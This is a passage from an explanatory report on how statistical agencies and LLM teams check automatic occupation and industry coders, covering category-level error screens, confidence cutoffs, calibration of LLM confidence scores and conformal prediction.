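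A bigger difficulty is that nobody can draw 150 texts from C without knowing which texts belong to C. Statistical agencies can use clerks' earlier codes for this, but an LLM team may have only the LLM's labels. If it draws 150 texts from each label, all 150 that Classifier 1 labeled C will be correct, and C will look perfect even though a third of its texts are missing. The missing texts were labeled B, so about 13 of the 150 texts in the B sample will belong to C. Since Classifier 1 labeled 3,380 texts B, the team would estimate that about 290 of them belong to C, close to the true 300. The team therefore has to check the samples for all the labels before it can judge any one of them.

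Test cases should also come from somewhere other than the training data. Gillman and Appel describe a company's program that learned industry codes from half of a file of survey answers. On the other half, it coded 52–58% of cases, with error rates of 9–11%. When it learned from the whole file and was tested on the 1990 Validation Sample, it coded only 42–49%, with error rates of 11–14%. Similarly, a prompted LLM can seem better than it is if its developers test it on the texts they used to improve the prompt.

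### Comparing category totals

Thompson and colleagues had a simple way to find the worst categories of the 2012 autocoder. They let the program code records that clerks had already coded, and compared the two totals for each code with a chi-square statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

$O_i$ is the number of cases to which the autocoder gave code $i$, and $E_i$ is the number to which clerks gave it. The team then picked out the codes that contributed most to the sum. In the four-category example, with the true totals in place of the clerks' totals, the contributions are:

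| Category | True total | Total, Classifier 1 | Contribution, Classifier 1 | Total, Classifier 2 | Contribution, Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 5,980 | 0.07 | 6,000 | 0 |
| B | 3,000 | 3,380 | 48 | 3,000 | 0 |
| C | 900 | 600 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 40 | 36 | 100 | 0 |

For Classifier 1, the screen correctly puts C at the top. It finds nothing wrong with Classifier 2, whose errors offset each other.

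The ranking also favors large categories. D lost 60% of its texts but comes after B, which grew by only 13%. Each category's contribution equals its squared percentage error times its size, so a rare category can lose most of its cases without reaching the top of the list. Sorting the categories a second time by percentage error, $(O_i - E_i)/E_i$, would solve this.

The contributions also grow with the number of texts. With a million texts and the same error rates, each would be 100 times larger. Thompson and colleagues' file had over 800,000 records, so many that even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so it made sense to use the statistic to rank codes rather than as a test.

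An LLM team can run this screen whenever it has two codings of the same texts. With the interviewers' codes as the reference, the totals from Zambia's labor force survey give contributions of about 430 for managers, about 120 for the armed forces, and about 70 for services and sales workers. The screen doesn't show which coding is wrong, so someone still has to read the cases.

Beckhusen and colleagues made a similar but coarser check when they compared the Census Bureau's old and new autocoders across 25 occupation groups. If the new program coded many nurses as physician assistants, their comparison wouldn't show it, because both occupations are in the same group.

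### The most confused pairs

A difference in totals doesn't show where the missing cases went. Thompson and colleagues therefore took the codes that the screen had flagged and listed the codes that clerks had most often chosen instead. When the autocoder chose 7860, elementary and secondary schools, the most common alternatives were:

| Clerks' code | Cases |
|---|---|
| Other schools and instruction (7890) | 153 |
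| Colleges and universities (7870) | 149 |
| Child day care services (8470) | 86 |
| Administration of human resources programs (9480) | 54 |

The team then read the records in the flagged categories, asked subject experts about the hard ones, and wrote fixed rules, called "hardcodes", for the common and straightforward errors. To give an invented example, a rule might assign 7870 whenever the employer's name contains "community college". The table shows how often the autocoder disagreed with the clerks before and after the team added the rules:

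| Coding rate | Industry, before | Industry, after | Occupation, before | Occupation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.97% | 1.01% | 4.86% | 4.49% |
| 40% | 2.24% | 2.12% | 6.29% | 5.30% |
| 50% | 3.95% | 3.96% | 10.00% | 8.35% |
| 60% | 5.65% | 5.39% | 15.73% | 13.43% |

With half of the cases coded, the rules removed about one in six disagreements on occupation, or roughly 6,600 cases. They made almost no difference to industry, perhaps because no single confusion was common enough. The four confusions listed for schools total only 442 cases in a file of over 800,000 records, so even a perfect rule for each would barely change the overall rate.

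Thompson and colleagues seem to have measured the improvement on the same file in which they found the confusions, which would make the rules look slightly better than they are. They also report only overall rates, so it isn't clear whether the totals for the flagged codes improved.

A rule that corrects errors can make category totals less accurate. Classifier 2 codes 25 C texts as D and 25 D texts as C. A rule that moved 20 of those C texts back to C would cut the classifier's mistakes from 500 to 480, but D's total would fall from 100, which was correct, to 80. Anyone who writes a rule for one direction of a confused pair should check the other direction too.

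A common confusion can do less harm than a rarer one. OPERAG mixed up two kinds of crop growers more often than it coded administrative professionals as managers, but only the second mistake changes the totals for broad groups.

When an LLM classifier confuses two categories, the usual remedy is to add a clearer definition or a worked example to the prompt. A new sentence in the prompt can change the label of any text, whereas a fixed rule affects only the texts it mentions. The team therefore has to rerun the whole test file after each change and compare every category, not just the two it was trying to separate. Beckhusen and colleagues conclude that rules or approximate text matching work better than an LLM for some write-ins and cost less to run. The Bureau's LLM autocoder takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one.

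### Tracing errors to a part of the system

Gillman and Appel looked for the steps in AIOCS, the 1990 census system, that produced the most errors. For each of the 132,000 cases from 1980, they recorded which line of the form had supplied the heavily weighted word that AIOCS searched for, and which line had best matched the winning index phrase. They then counted the right and wrong codes for each combination in a table they called a decision matrix.

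AIOCS produced 64.5% of its accepted industry codes by taking both the word and the best match from the industry line, and 6.5% of these codes were wrong. It produced another 16.6% by matching an index phrase against a "pseudo-phrase", apparently a text that it put together from several lines. About a quarter of these codes were wrong, and these errors made up 40% of all industry errors.

The researchers then switched the pseudo-phrase off and ran the file again:

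| | Coding rate, with | Coding rate, without | Error rate, with | Error rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 58.6% | 54.7% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Occupation | 37.7% | 36.5% | 13.9% | 11.6% |

Without the pseudo-phrase, AIOCS assigned about 1,600 fewer occupation codes and made about 1,300 fewer errors, so it lost only about 300 correct codes. For industry, it assigned about 5,100 fewer codes but made only about 2,100 fewer errors, so clerks would have had to code some 3,000 cases that the program had been getting right. Gillman and Appel decided to keep the pseudo-phrase for industry and look for a better version for occupation.

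Removing the pseudo-phrase reduced industry errors by only 27%, even though it had caused 40% of them. Presumably AIOCS then coded some of these cases in another way and still got them wrong. Removing a component is therefore unlikely to reduce errors by more than the share it causes.

Gillman and Appel also looked for index phrases that the system never used. They ran the 1980 and 1990 test files and recorded the three best phrases for each case. Only 51% of the 20,593 industry phrases and 43% of the 30,359 occupation phrases ever appeared among these. They didn't yet know whether the unused phrases belonged mostly to categories that AIOCS rarely managed to code. An LLM team can similarly list the labels its classifier never assigns.

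OPERAG also has separate steps, and a team could count, for each category, how many correct codes such a system loses at each step. If a category loses most of its cases at retrieval, it probably needs a better description in the index, and a better LLM would hardly help.

A single-prompt classifier has no steps to separate, but you can remove a definition or an example and see which categories change, much as Kononykhina and colleagues varied the parts of their system. If a respondent's answer is too vague, the code may be wrong even when every part of the system works as intended, so tracing the error won't reveal anything to fix.

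### Macro-F1 and small categories

Measure compared three coders on the BLS gold standard by accuracy and by macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores. The human codes were the ones that the agency had originally assigned. Logistic regression was the method the BLS was already using for automatic coding, and the neural network was its proposed replacement. The results for occupation were:

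| | Human coders | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, detailed codes | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Macro-F1, detailed codes | 46.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
| Accuracy, first two digits | 83.4% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Macro-F1, first two digits | 76.6 | 86.2 | 81.0 |

On detailed codes, the neural network had the highest accuracy and macro-F1. The low macro-F1 scores indicate that all three coders did much worse on many rare occupations than their accuracy suggests.

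The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 was widest for the secondary source of the injury. Human coders had an accuracy of 79.4% on this variable but a macro-F1 of only 18.2, presumably because most injuries have no secondary source and "none" is usually right.

On the first two digits of the occupation code, the neural network had higher accuracy than logistic regression but a macro-F1 about 5 points lower, which could mean that it was neglecting some of the smaller groups. Measure warns against reading much into this, because a few cases can change the score a great deal. Suppose only two of the test cases come from legal occupations. A coder who gets both right and puts nobody else there has an F1 of 100 for that group, while a coder who misses both has an F1 of zero. With 23 major groups, this difference changes macro-F1 by more than 4 points, so two cases out of about 1,000 could explain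 most of the gap.

Macro-F1 also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The scores of 0.82 for Classifier 1 and 0.88 for Classifier 2 don't reveal that one has badly wrong totals and the other has perfect ones. When a study of an LLM classifier reports macro-F1, it should also list each category's precision, recall and number of test cases, so that readers can see whether a low score comes from a real weakness or from chance errors on two texts.

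### Scoring at several levels of detail

Official occupation codes are hierarchical. In the 2010 US Standard Occupational Classification, the first two digits give one of 23 major groups and all six digits give one of 840 detailed occupations. In Measure's results, human coders chose the wrong detailed code 31.7% of the time but the wrong major group only 16.6% of the time. About half of their errors stayed within the right major group and so did not affect statistics at that level.

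Human coders also agree more often on broad codes. *Occupation Coding of Job Titles*, which describes a Canadian autocoder, cites Mannetje and Kromhout's review of manual coding, in which agreement rates ranged from 44% to 89% for codes with four or five digits and from 75% to 97% for single-digit codes. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the codes are.

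Several research teams have scored NIOCCS, a free autocoder from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, at two levels. Schmitz and Forst (2016), in *Industry and Occupation in the Electronic Health Record*, tested version 2 on 359 answers to a health survey in Illinois. Buckner-Petty, Dale and Evanoff (2018) tested version 3 on two groups of workers in *Efficiency of autocoding programs for converting job descriptors into standard occupational classification*. For *Determining occupation for National Violent Death Reporting System records*, Davis, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2021) tested it on death records of people who had died by suicide. All three used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement:

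| Study | Answers | Share coded | Kappa, first two digits | Kappa, detailed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitz and Forst, high-confidence setting | 359 | 31–36% | 0.84 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Buckner-Petty and colleagues, studies of arm and hand disorders | 1,823 | 85% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Buckner-Petty and colleagues, telephone survey | 1,496 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Davis and colleagues, death records | 6,713 | 86% | 0.74 | 0.68 |

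(Schmitz and Forst compared the last four digits on their own rather than the whole code, and Davis and colleagues had detailed reference codes for only 4,276 of their records.)

In the Illinois survey, the two human coders agreed with each other on the last four digits with a kappa of only 0.58. NIOCCS agreed more closely with their joint decision, but it coded only about a third of the answers, probably the easier ones.

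Agreement can be misleading if a program skips many cases. When Buckner-Petty and colleagues left out the industry codes they had looked up for the 1,823 workers, kappa for the first two digits barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75, but the share of answers that NIOCCS coded fell from 85% to 31%. The share of all workers who received the right major group, which the researchers call "effectiveness", fell from 67% to 24%. Effectiveness is worth calculating for each category, because a category whose members write vague answers can lose most of its cases even if none are coded wrongly.

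#### Results by group

Davis and colleagues also broke their results down by major group. Overall agreement between NIOCCS and the code on the death certificate was 76%, but it was 94% for construction workers and only 23% for people in business and financial occupations.

Agreement also differed between white people (76%) and Hispanic people (49%), and the difference remained within many occupation groups. Among sales workers, agreement was 89% for white people and 21% for Hispanic people, although there were only 43 Hispanic sales workers. Among construction workers, the gap was small, at 94% and 88%. Checking only whole categories would show 81% agreement for sales workers and might miss the gap between white and Hispanic workers.

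The program's errors may not explain the whole gap. Clerks in different states assigned the reference codes, and Davis and colleagues had to assume that they all used the 2002 census code list. If a state with many Hispanic residents used a different list, some of the program's correct codes would count as wrong.

#### Levels that fit the purpose

The official hierarchy doesn't always match the distinctions that matter to users. The industry classification puts book printing under manufacturing and book publishing under information, so confusing the two counts as a large error. Measure's neural network learned to place them close together, which he considers more useful than the official arrangement.

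Codes can be scored more directly by what people use them for. Health researchers often link occupation codes to O*NET, a US database that describes the physical and mental demands of each job. Buckner-Petty and colleagues found that NIOCCS's codes mostly led to similar estimates of physical demands as manual codes, even when the detailed codes differed. A complaints department could likewise count only the mistakes that send a complaint to the wrong team. But these scores can also vary between groups. In the death records, the correlation between job demands from automatic and manual codes was 0.76–0.83 overall, but only 0.26–0.55 for Hispanic people.

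All of these evaluations may be out of date, because NIOCCS now uses machine-learning models, according to its entry in the US health department's list of AI systems (HHS, *NIOSH Industry and Occupation Computerized Coding System (NIOCCS)*). CDC's *About Output* explains that the current version gives a probability for each code and flags unexpected combinations of industry and occupation. These flags don't require expert codes. If an LLM assigns two labels to each text, its users could count the implausible combinations for each label and start by checking the labels with the most.

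### False alarms

Anyone who checks hundreds of categories will find some that look bad by chance. If all 460 or so categories in a file like the 1990 Validation Sample had a true error rate of 10% and 150 cases each, the measured rates would still range from about 3% to 18%, and it would be easy to invent reasons for the highest ones.

Gillman and Appel ran into this problem when they wanted to know whether they could add census answers to a test file of answers from other surveys. For every category, they compared AIOCS's scores on the two kinds of answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They set the test so that each category had a 10% chance of failing even if there was no real difference. With 570 categories, about 57 would then fail by chance. To judge whether the actual number was too high, they used the binomial distribution,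 which gives the probability of at least $f$ failures among $K$ categories:

$$P(\text{at least } f) = \sum_{k=f}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{K-k}$$

Two thirds of the categories failed, which would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. The survey and census answers clearly differed, perhaps because trained interviewers had collected the survey answers while people had filled in the census forms themselves.

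This test can show that something is wrong overall, but not which categories are responsible. The simplest way to find them is to retest the suspicious categories on new cases. If an agency tests 570 sound categories and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 28 will fail. Only one or two will fail again on a second, independent test. Retesting also makes sense for short lists of labels, since a team that tests 12 sound labels at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

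Requiring two failures also makes real problems easier to miss. Suppose an error rate of 10% is acceptable and a category has a rate of 15%. With 150 cases in each test, it would fail the first test about 63% of the time and both tests only about 40% of the time. It is therefore worth using more cases in the second round, when few categories are left to check. With 600 new cases, the category would fail the second test about 98% of the time.

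## How were confidence cutoffs used to limit errors?

An agency can't always fix the weak categories it finds in its autocoder, but it can keep some of the errors out of the published statistics by accepting only codes whose confidence score reaches a cutoff and sending the other cases to clerks. A higher cutoff lets fewer errors through but gives clerks more work.

### A cutoff for each category

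For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau set a separate cutoff for every code, using a method that Chen, Creecy and Appel published in 1993. Gillman and Appel explain that AIOCS handled some categories better than others, so the same score could mean a reliable code in one category and a doubtful one in another.

To set the cutoff for waiters, the Bureau took all the test cases that AIOCS had coded as waiters and sorted them from the highest score to the lowest. It then went down the list and calculated, at each case, the share of codes so far that matched the experts' codes:

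$$M_k = \frac{\text{correct codes among the first } k \text{ cases}}{k}$$

The cutoff is the score of the last case at which $M_k$ still meets the target. With ten invented cases and a target of 85%, the list might look like this:

| Case | Program's code | Correct so far | $M_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | right | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 3 | right | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 4 | right | 4 of 4 | 100% |
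| 5 | wrong | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 6 | right | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 7 | right | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 8 | wrong | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 9 | wrong | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 10 | right | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The share drops below 85% at the fifth case, rises back above it at the seventh, and stays below it from the eighth on. The program therefore accepts the first seven codes, one of which is wrong. A clerk codes the other three, including the tenth, which the program had coded correctly.

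With so few cases, the cutoff depends heavily on luck. If the seventh code had been wrong too, the program would have accepted only four. The last point that meets the target also tends to meet it partly by luck, so the accepted codes will probably be slightly less accurate on new cases than on the test file.

Errors among the highest-scoring cases lower the share of correct codes the most. If the first two codes are wrong, the next 12 must all be right before the share reaches 85%. Gillman and Appel found that in categories where AIOCS coded almost nothing, the usual problem was a few miscoded cases with very high scores. Correcting them would have let the program code many more cases.

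A more basic limitation of category cutoffs is that they control precision but not recall. The Bureau grouped the test cases by the code that AIOCS had assigned, so cases that belonged in a category but received another code didn't count against that category. Classifier 1 would meet an 85% target in every category without referring any texts, even though it misses a third of the texts that belong in C.

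The Bureau's accuracy targets for the 1990 census were 85% for industry and 80% for occupation. AIOCS coded 57% of industry answers and 37% of occupation answers, with error rates of 6.2% and 11.8%, well below the 15% and 20% that the targets allowed. Errors were lower partly because each category had to meet the target and many exceeded it. Another reason is that AIOCS often gave the same score to many cases in a category, so a cutoff had to accept or reject them together.

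If cases 6, 7 and 8 in the table had the same score, the program would have to accept all three or none. Accepting them would lower the share of correct codes to 75%, so the cutoff would move back to the fourth case. The program would code four cases instead of seven and get all four right. Ties therefore lower both the coding rate and the error rate. On the test files, AIOCS's share of correct codes typically differed from the target by 5 or more points. A software company's neural network, which produced fewer ties, came much closer, with 86.6% correct for a target of 85% and 82.9% for a target of 80%.

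Strict cutoffs also reject correct codes. Among the occupation codes that AIOCS generated with its most productive methods but rejected for a low score, about two thirds were right. Gillman and Appel calculated a second cutoff for each category from these rejected cases alone. This raised the occupation coding rate by more than 4 percentage points, and the error rate fell slightly.

### How strict a cutoff should be

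The Bureau chose its 1990 targets to match the error rates it expected from census clerks. For its regular surveys, such as the Current Population Survey, it tuned the same program, AIOCS, to match its permanent coders. On test files, AIOCS coded an estimated 44% of industry answers and 14% of occupation answers, with error rates of 5.3% and 6.3%. The occupation error rate was about half that in the census, but clerks had to code the other 86% of occupation answers. The stricter tuning may not explain the whole drop in the share coded automatically, because survey answers differ from census answers and the occupation share was far below what the researchers had expected.

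The Bureau accepted many more automated codes for the 2000 census. Its autocoder assigned 59% of industry codes and 56% of occupation codes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker* (2005). Thompson and colleagues report that a later review found disagreement rates of about 10% for industry and 13% for occupation. They could have reached similar coding rates with the 2012 autocoder but decided that the extra codes were not worth the loss of quality.

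The team first limited disagreement between the program and the clerks to 5%, because clerks had to keep their own error rate at or below 5%. This limit would have let the program code 56% of industry answers and 40% of occupation answers. But many clerks had error rates below 5%, and a disagreement doesn't show whether the program or the clerk was wrong. The team therefore had the most experienced clerks recode 1,000 industry cases and 1,000 occupation cases on which the two had disagreed, with as much time as they needed. These cases were spread over the whole range of scores.

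For each case, the team compared both original codes with the new expert code:

$$\text{DIFF} = a - c$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the autocoder's code matched the expert's and −1 if it didn't, and $c$ is the same for the clerk's code. Since the autocoder and the clerk had disagreed, DIFF is 2 if the autocoder was right, −2 if the clerk was right and 0 if neither was. The team sorted the cases from highest to lowest score and added up DIFF in that order. The total rose at first, because codes with high scores were usually right, then fell. The cutoff was the score at which the total became consistently negative.

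Suppose there are eight disagreements. The autocoder wins the first, second and fourth, neither wins the third, and the clerk wins the last four. The running total is 2, 4, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, so the program would accept seven codes. As a group, these seven are as good as the clerks' codes. But the clerk was right on the last three of them, so stopping after the fourth would have given better data. The method accepts some worse codes to reduce clerical work.

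In the real data, the total for occupation turned slightly negative at a coding rate of about 40% but didn't drop sharply until 43%, where Thompson and colleagues set the cutoff. At the final cutoffs, 4.5% of industry codes and 5.9% of occupation codes differed from the clerks'.

The BLS chose the cutoff that gave the best overall quality rather than the break-even point. According to Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, it tested every cutoff from 0 to 100%. For each one, it combined the autocoder's codes above the cutoff with the human codes below it and compared the result with the gold standard. In the example with eight disagreements, this method would put the cutoff after the fourth case.

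The BLS also expanded automatic coding cautiously. In 2014 it used automatic codes only for occupation, and only for 26% of cases. The share rose to 77% by 2017, and Measure expected it to reach 91% in 2018. Automatic coding of the source of the injury, which is harder to code, began in 2016 with 14% of cases.

The Census Bureau in 2012 and the BLS each chose one cutoff for a whole variable. With only 1,000 test cases, neither could have set separate cutoffs for hundreds of categories.

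### One cutoff for 570 occupations

The Census Bureau's LLM autocoder also applies one cutoff, 0.82, to every code, which according to Beckhusen and colleagues leads to an error rate of about 6%. That overall rate is possible even if the program does very badly in some categories. For example, it could be wrong in 3% of the cases in categories that contain nine tenths of the accepted codes, and in 33% of the cases in the other categories:

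$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 33\% = 6\%$$

If the program's probabilities are accurate, a code that just reaches the 0.82 cutoff has an 18% chance of being wrong. The error rate across all accepted codes is much lower because most of them score well above the cutoff.

The same cutoff can give different accuracy in different programs, so an agency that replaces its autocoder has to choose the cutoff again. The UK's Office for National Statistics aimed for 95% correct codes and reached this with a cutoff of only 0.6, according to the ONS Data Science Campus's *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*. Some users follow a much stricter rule, accepting a code only if its own estimated chance of being correct is above 95%. Langezaal and colleagues cite estimates that this would save between 20% and 56% of the coding work, depending on the data.

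The Census Bureau could probably set separate cutoffs for many of its categories, since it has hundreds of thousands of answers that clerks have coded. These would limit errors in categories whose codes are often wrong. They would help less with the taxi drivers in the earlier example, who write only "driver" and whom the program codes as truck drivers with a probability of 83%. That probability is accurate, and the truck driver code may be right often enough overall to meet any reasonable target, but the people miscoded all belong to one small category.

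Statistics Canada used a rule that could catch such cases. Tourigny and Moloney, in *The 1991 Canadian Census of Population Experience with Automated Coding*, explain that its program compared the best score, $P_1$, with the second-best score, $P_2$. It assigned the code only if $P_1$ was high enough and the relative gap was also large enough:

$$\frac{P_1 - P_2}{P_1} \ge \text{required gap}$$

Two answers can have the same top probability, 0.83, but different gaps between the top two codes, measured as a share of the top probability. If the remaining 0.17 belongs entirely to taxi drivers, the gap is 80%. If it is split evenly among 17 occupations, the gap is 99%. The same share of codes will be wrong in both cases, but in the first case all the miscoded people are taxi drivers. Requiring a gap of at least 90% would send answers of the first kind to a clerk.

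Statistics Canada applied this rule only to the question about where people had lived five years earlier. For other questions, such as those on religion and language, it accepted an answer only if it matched an entry in the reference file after some standardization of the wording. It deliberately left some ambiguous answers out of the file. For example, "Quebec" can mean the city or the province, so a coder looked at the person's other answers. When a place name remained ambiguous, the agency gave it a temporary code and later picked one of the possible places at random, in proportion to how often each occurred. Individual codes could still be wrong, but the ambiguous cases did not all go to the largest place.

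The program coded 92% of 16 million answers, none of them to questions about industry or occupation, and the final error rate was below 1%, compared with 4–8% in earlier censuses. Gillman and Appel describe a test before the census in which the same software had an error rate of 3.4% for mother tongue but 31.1% for the main line of the occupation answer.

### What an LLM offers as a score

The Census Bureau's LLM autocoder has output layers that give a probability for every code. A prompted LLM only writes text, so its users have to get a confidence score another way. An LLM calculates a probability for each token (a small piece of text) it writes, so users can take the probability of the token that names the category. They can also ask the model how confident it is, or run the same prompt several times and count how often it gives the same answer.

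People often judge such scores by their calibration. Scores are well calibrated if 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct, 70% of those with a score of 0.7, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{score}_b\bigr|$$

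where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. LLMs tend to be overconfident, as *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes. Of the answers with scores above 0.9, far fewer than 90% may be right.

A useful cutoff requires more than good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has zero calibration error if it gives every answer a score equal to its overall accuracy. If a classifier is 95% accurate and reports "95%" for every text, no cutoff can separate its correct labels from its wrong ones.

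Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label short texts as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the texts would give 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching at least 98% would require rejecting 39.7%, because no cutoff lies in between. AIOCS's tied scores caused the same problem in 1990.

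Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the ties by also using the probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model writes "95", but the first digit has a probability of 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the second is certain to be 5. The confidence is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92. With these finer scores, rejecting only 28.1% of the texts would be enough to reach 98% accuracy.

The team compared the methods on four classification tasks. In the table, the rejection score is an average of the accuracy one gets at every possible rejection rate, so higher is better:

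| Source of the score | Share of scores at the five most common values | Rejection score | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four runs | 100% | 0.683 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.723 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence with digit probabilities | 1% | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0% | 0.652 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

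Random numbers used as confidence scores had a lower calibration error than any of the four real methods, but they were the worst guide to which labels to reject. Agreement over repeated runs was only a slightly better guide, perhaps because four runs can produce only a few different scores and a model often repeats its mistakes. The best method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

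It isn't settled which kind of score is best in general. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with the measurement method, even when the answers are the same.

These are averages over all the categories in a task, so they could hide a category in which the model is confidently wrong. Direct evidence of such differences exists for languages, but not for labels. On a set of multiple-choice questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. Six of the seven models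 had this gap. A team that chose its cutoff on English texts could therefore accept many more wrong labels in other languages than it expected.

The 1990 method avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need calibrated scores, only that codes with higher scores within a category are more often right. A team with 12 labels could take 150 texts that the LLM gave each label, have people label them independently, and set a cutoff for each label from the running share the LLM got right. The LLM's stated confidence would be a poor score for this, since more than half of the texts might be tied.

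### Lists of possible codes

Conformal prediction is a modern method that can limit how many cases each category loses, which the 1990 cutoffs couldn't do. It gives a list of possible categories for each text instead of a single one. Suppose an agency wants at least 90% of the people in every occupation to have the right code on their list. For taxi drivers, it takes a set of test cases that truly belong to taxi drivers and looks up the probability that the classifier gave to the taxi driver code in each. It then finds a threshold low enough to include about 90% of these cases. If $s$ is one minus the probability and there are $n_y$ test cases in category $y$, the threshold $q_y$ is

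$$q_y = \text{the } \lceil (n_y + 1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest value of } s$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the agency allows, here 0.1, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 150 taxi drivers, $q_y$ is the 136th smallest value. The list for a new answer contains every category whose $s$ is no higher than that category's threshold. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{right category is on the list} \mid \text{category is } y) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } y$$

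It holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, as long as the new cases in a category resemble its test cases.

In the earlier example, 30% of taxi drivers write only "driver", and the program gives the taxi driver code a probability of 17% for all of them. To list the right code for 90% of taxi drivers, the threshold has to be 17% or lower. Everyone who writes "driver" will then have both "taxi driver" and "truck driver" on their list, and an agency that automatically codes only answers with a single code on the list will send them all to a clerk.

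The guarantee applies to the lists, not to the codes the program assigns on its own. Suppose the guarantee allows 10% of the lists in an occupation to miss the right code. If half of the people in that occupation get a list with only one code, and the longer lists always contain the right code, then all of the allowed misses fall on the one-code lists, and 20% of those lists could be wrong.

The lists also get very long when categories are rare. If a category has eight test cases and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the formula sets its threshold at the ninth smallest of eight values, which doesn't exist, so the category has to go on every list to keep the guarantee. If 100 of 570 occupations had fewer than nine test cases, every list would contain at least 100 codes. Slightly larger categories have thresholds, but these are noisy, and *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports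 that this often makes the lists too long as well.

A simpler version uses one threshold for all categories and guarantees only that 90% of all cases have the right code on their list. Like overall accuracy, this average can hide poor results in individual categories. In the four-category example, the lists could include the right category for 95% of the texts in A and B, 50% in C and none in D, and the average would still be 90%. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, propose thresholds between the two versions, so that users can accept somewhat longer lists that include the right code more often for rare categories. They tested this on photographs of 1,081 plant species and on a second collection with 8,142 classes.

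*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) presents a method that instead guarantees the average of the categories' coverage rates, with rare and common categories counting equally. The method needs far fewer test cases per category, but the average can meet its target even when one category has poor coverage. For example, coverage of 100% in categories A, B and C and 60% in D averages 90%. The lists also become useless if too many categories have no test cases. With 570 equally weighted categories and a target of 90%, every list would contain all 570 codes if more than about 57 categories had none. An agency can avoid this by giving the missing categories less weight, but then the guarantee provides little assurance about coverage in those categories.

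### The cases left for people

Any cutoff changes the work that clerks do, because the program takes mostly easy cases. The 1990 census shows this clearly. As a quality check, the Bureau had three clerks independently code samples of cases, including some that the computer had already coded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* gives the results:

| Coded by | Share of industry items | Three clerks agreed | Accuracy | Share of occupation items | Three clerks agreed | Accuracy |
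|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 57.8% | 75.5% | 90% | 36.8% | 67.2% | 87% |
| Ordinary clerks | 36.0% | 48.2% | 87% | 56.8% | 45.7% | 86% |
| Referral clerks | 6.2% | 46.7% | 86% | 6.4% | 46.4% | 87% |

All three clerks agreed on about three quarters of the industry items that the computer had coded, but on fewer than half of those it had left to people. Ordinary clerks passed 13.1% of industry items on to referral clerks and only 9.2% of occupation items, although the Bureau had expected industry to be easier to code. This was probably because the computer had already coded the easy industry items.

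The figures somewhat overstate the clerks' accuracy, because a clerk's code counted as wrong only if the other two clerks agreed on a different one. Cases on which all three differed added no errors, and they made up 9.4% of the ordinary clerks' industry items and 11.3% of their occupation items. The computer's error rates in this table, 10% and 13%, are higher than the 6.2% and 11.8% that Gillman and Appel report. The table includes people for whom the computer coded only one of the two items, which may explain part of the difference.

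Clerks' error rate is likely to rise after an agency introduces an autocoder, even if they work as well as before, because the program leaves them the harder cases. Suppose clerks make mistakes in 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and 70% of cases are easy. Their error rate is 9.5% when they code everything and 20% when the program takes all the easy cases. A fixed limit such as the Census Bureau's 6% becomes harder to meet as the program improves.

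He and Schonlau found that programs and people tend to make similar mistakes, so referring answers to human coders also corrects fewer mistakes than one might hope. In Canada, the 8% of answers that people coded by hand were the main source of the remaining errors.

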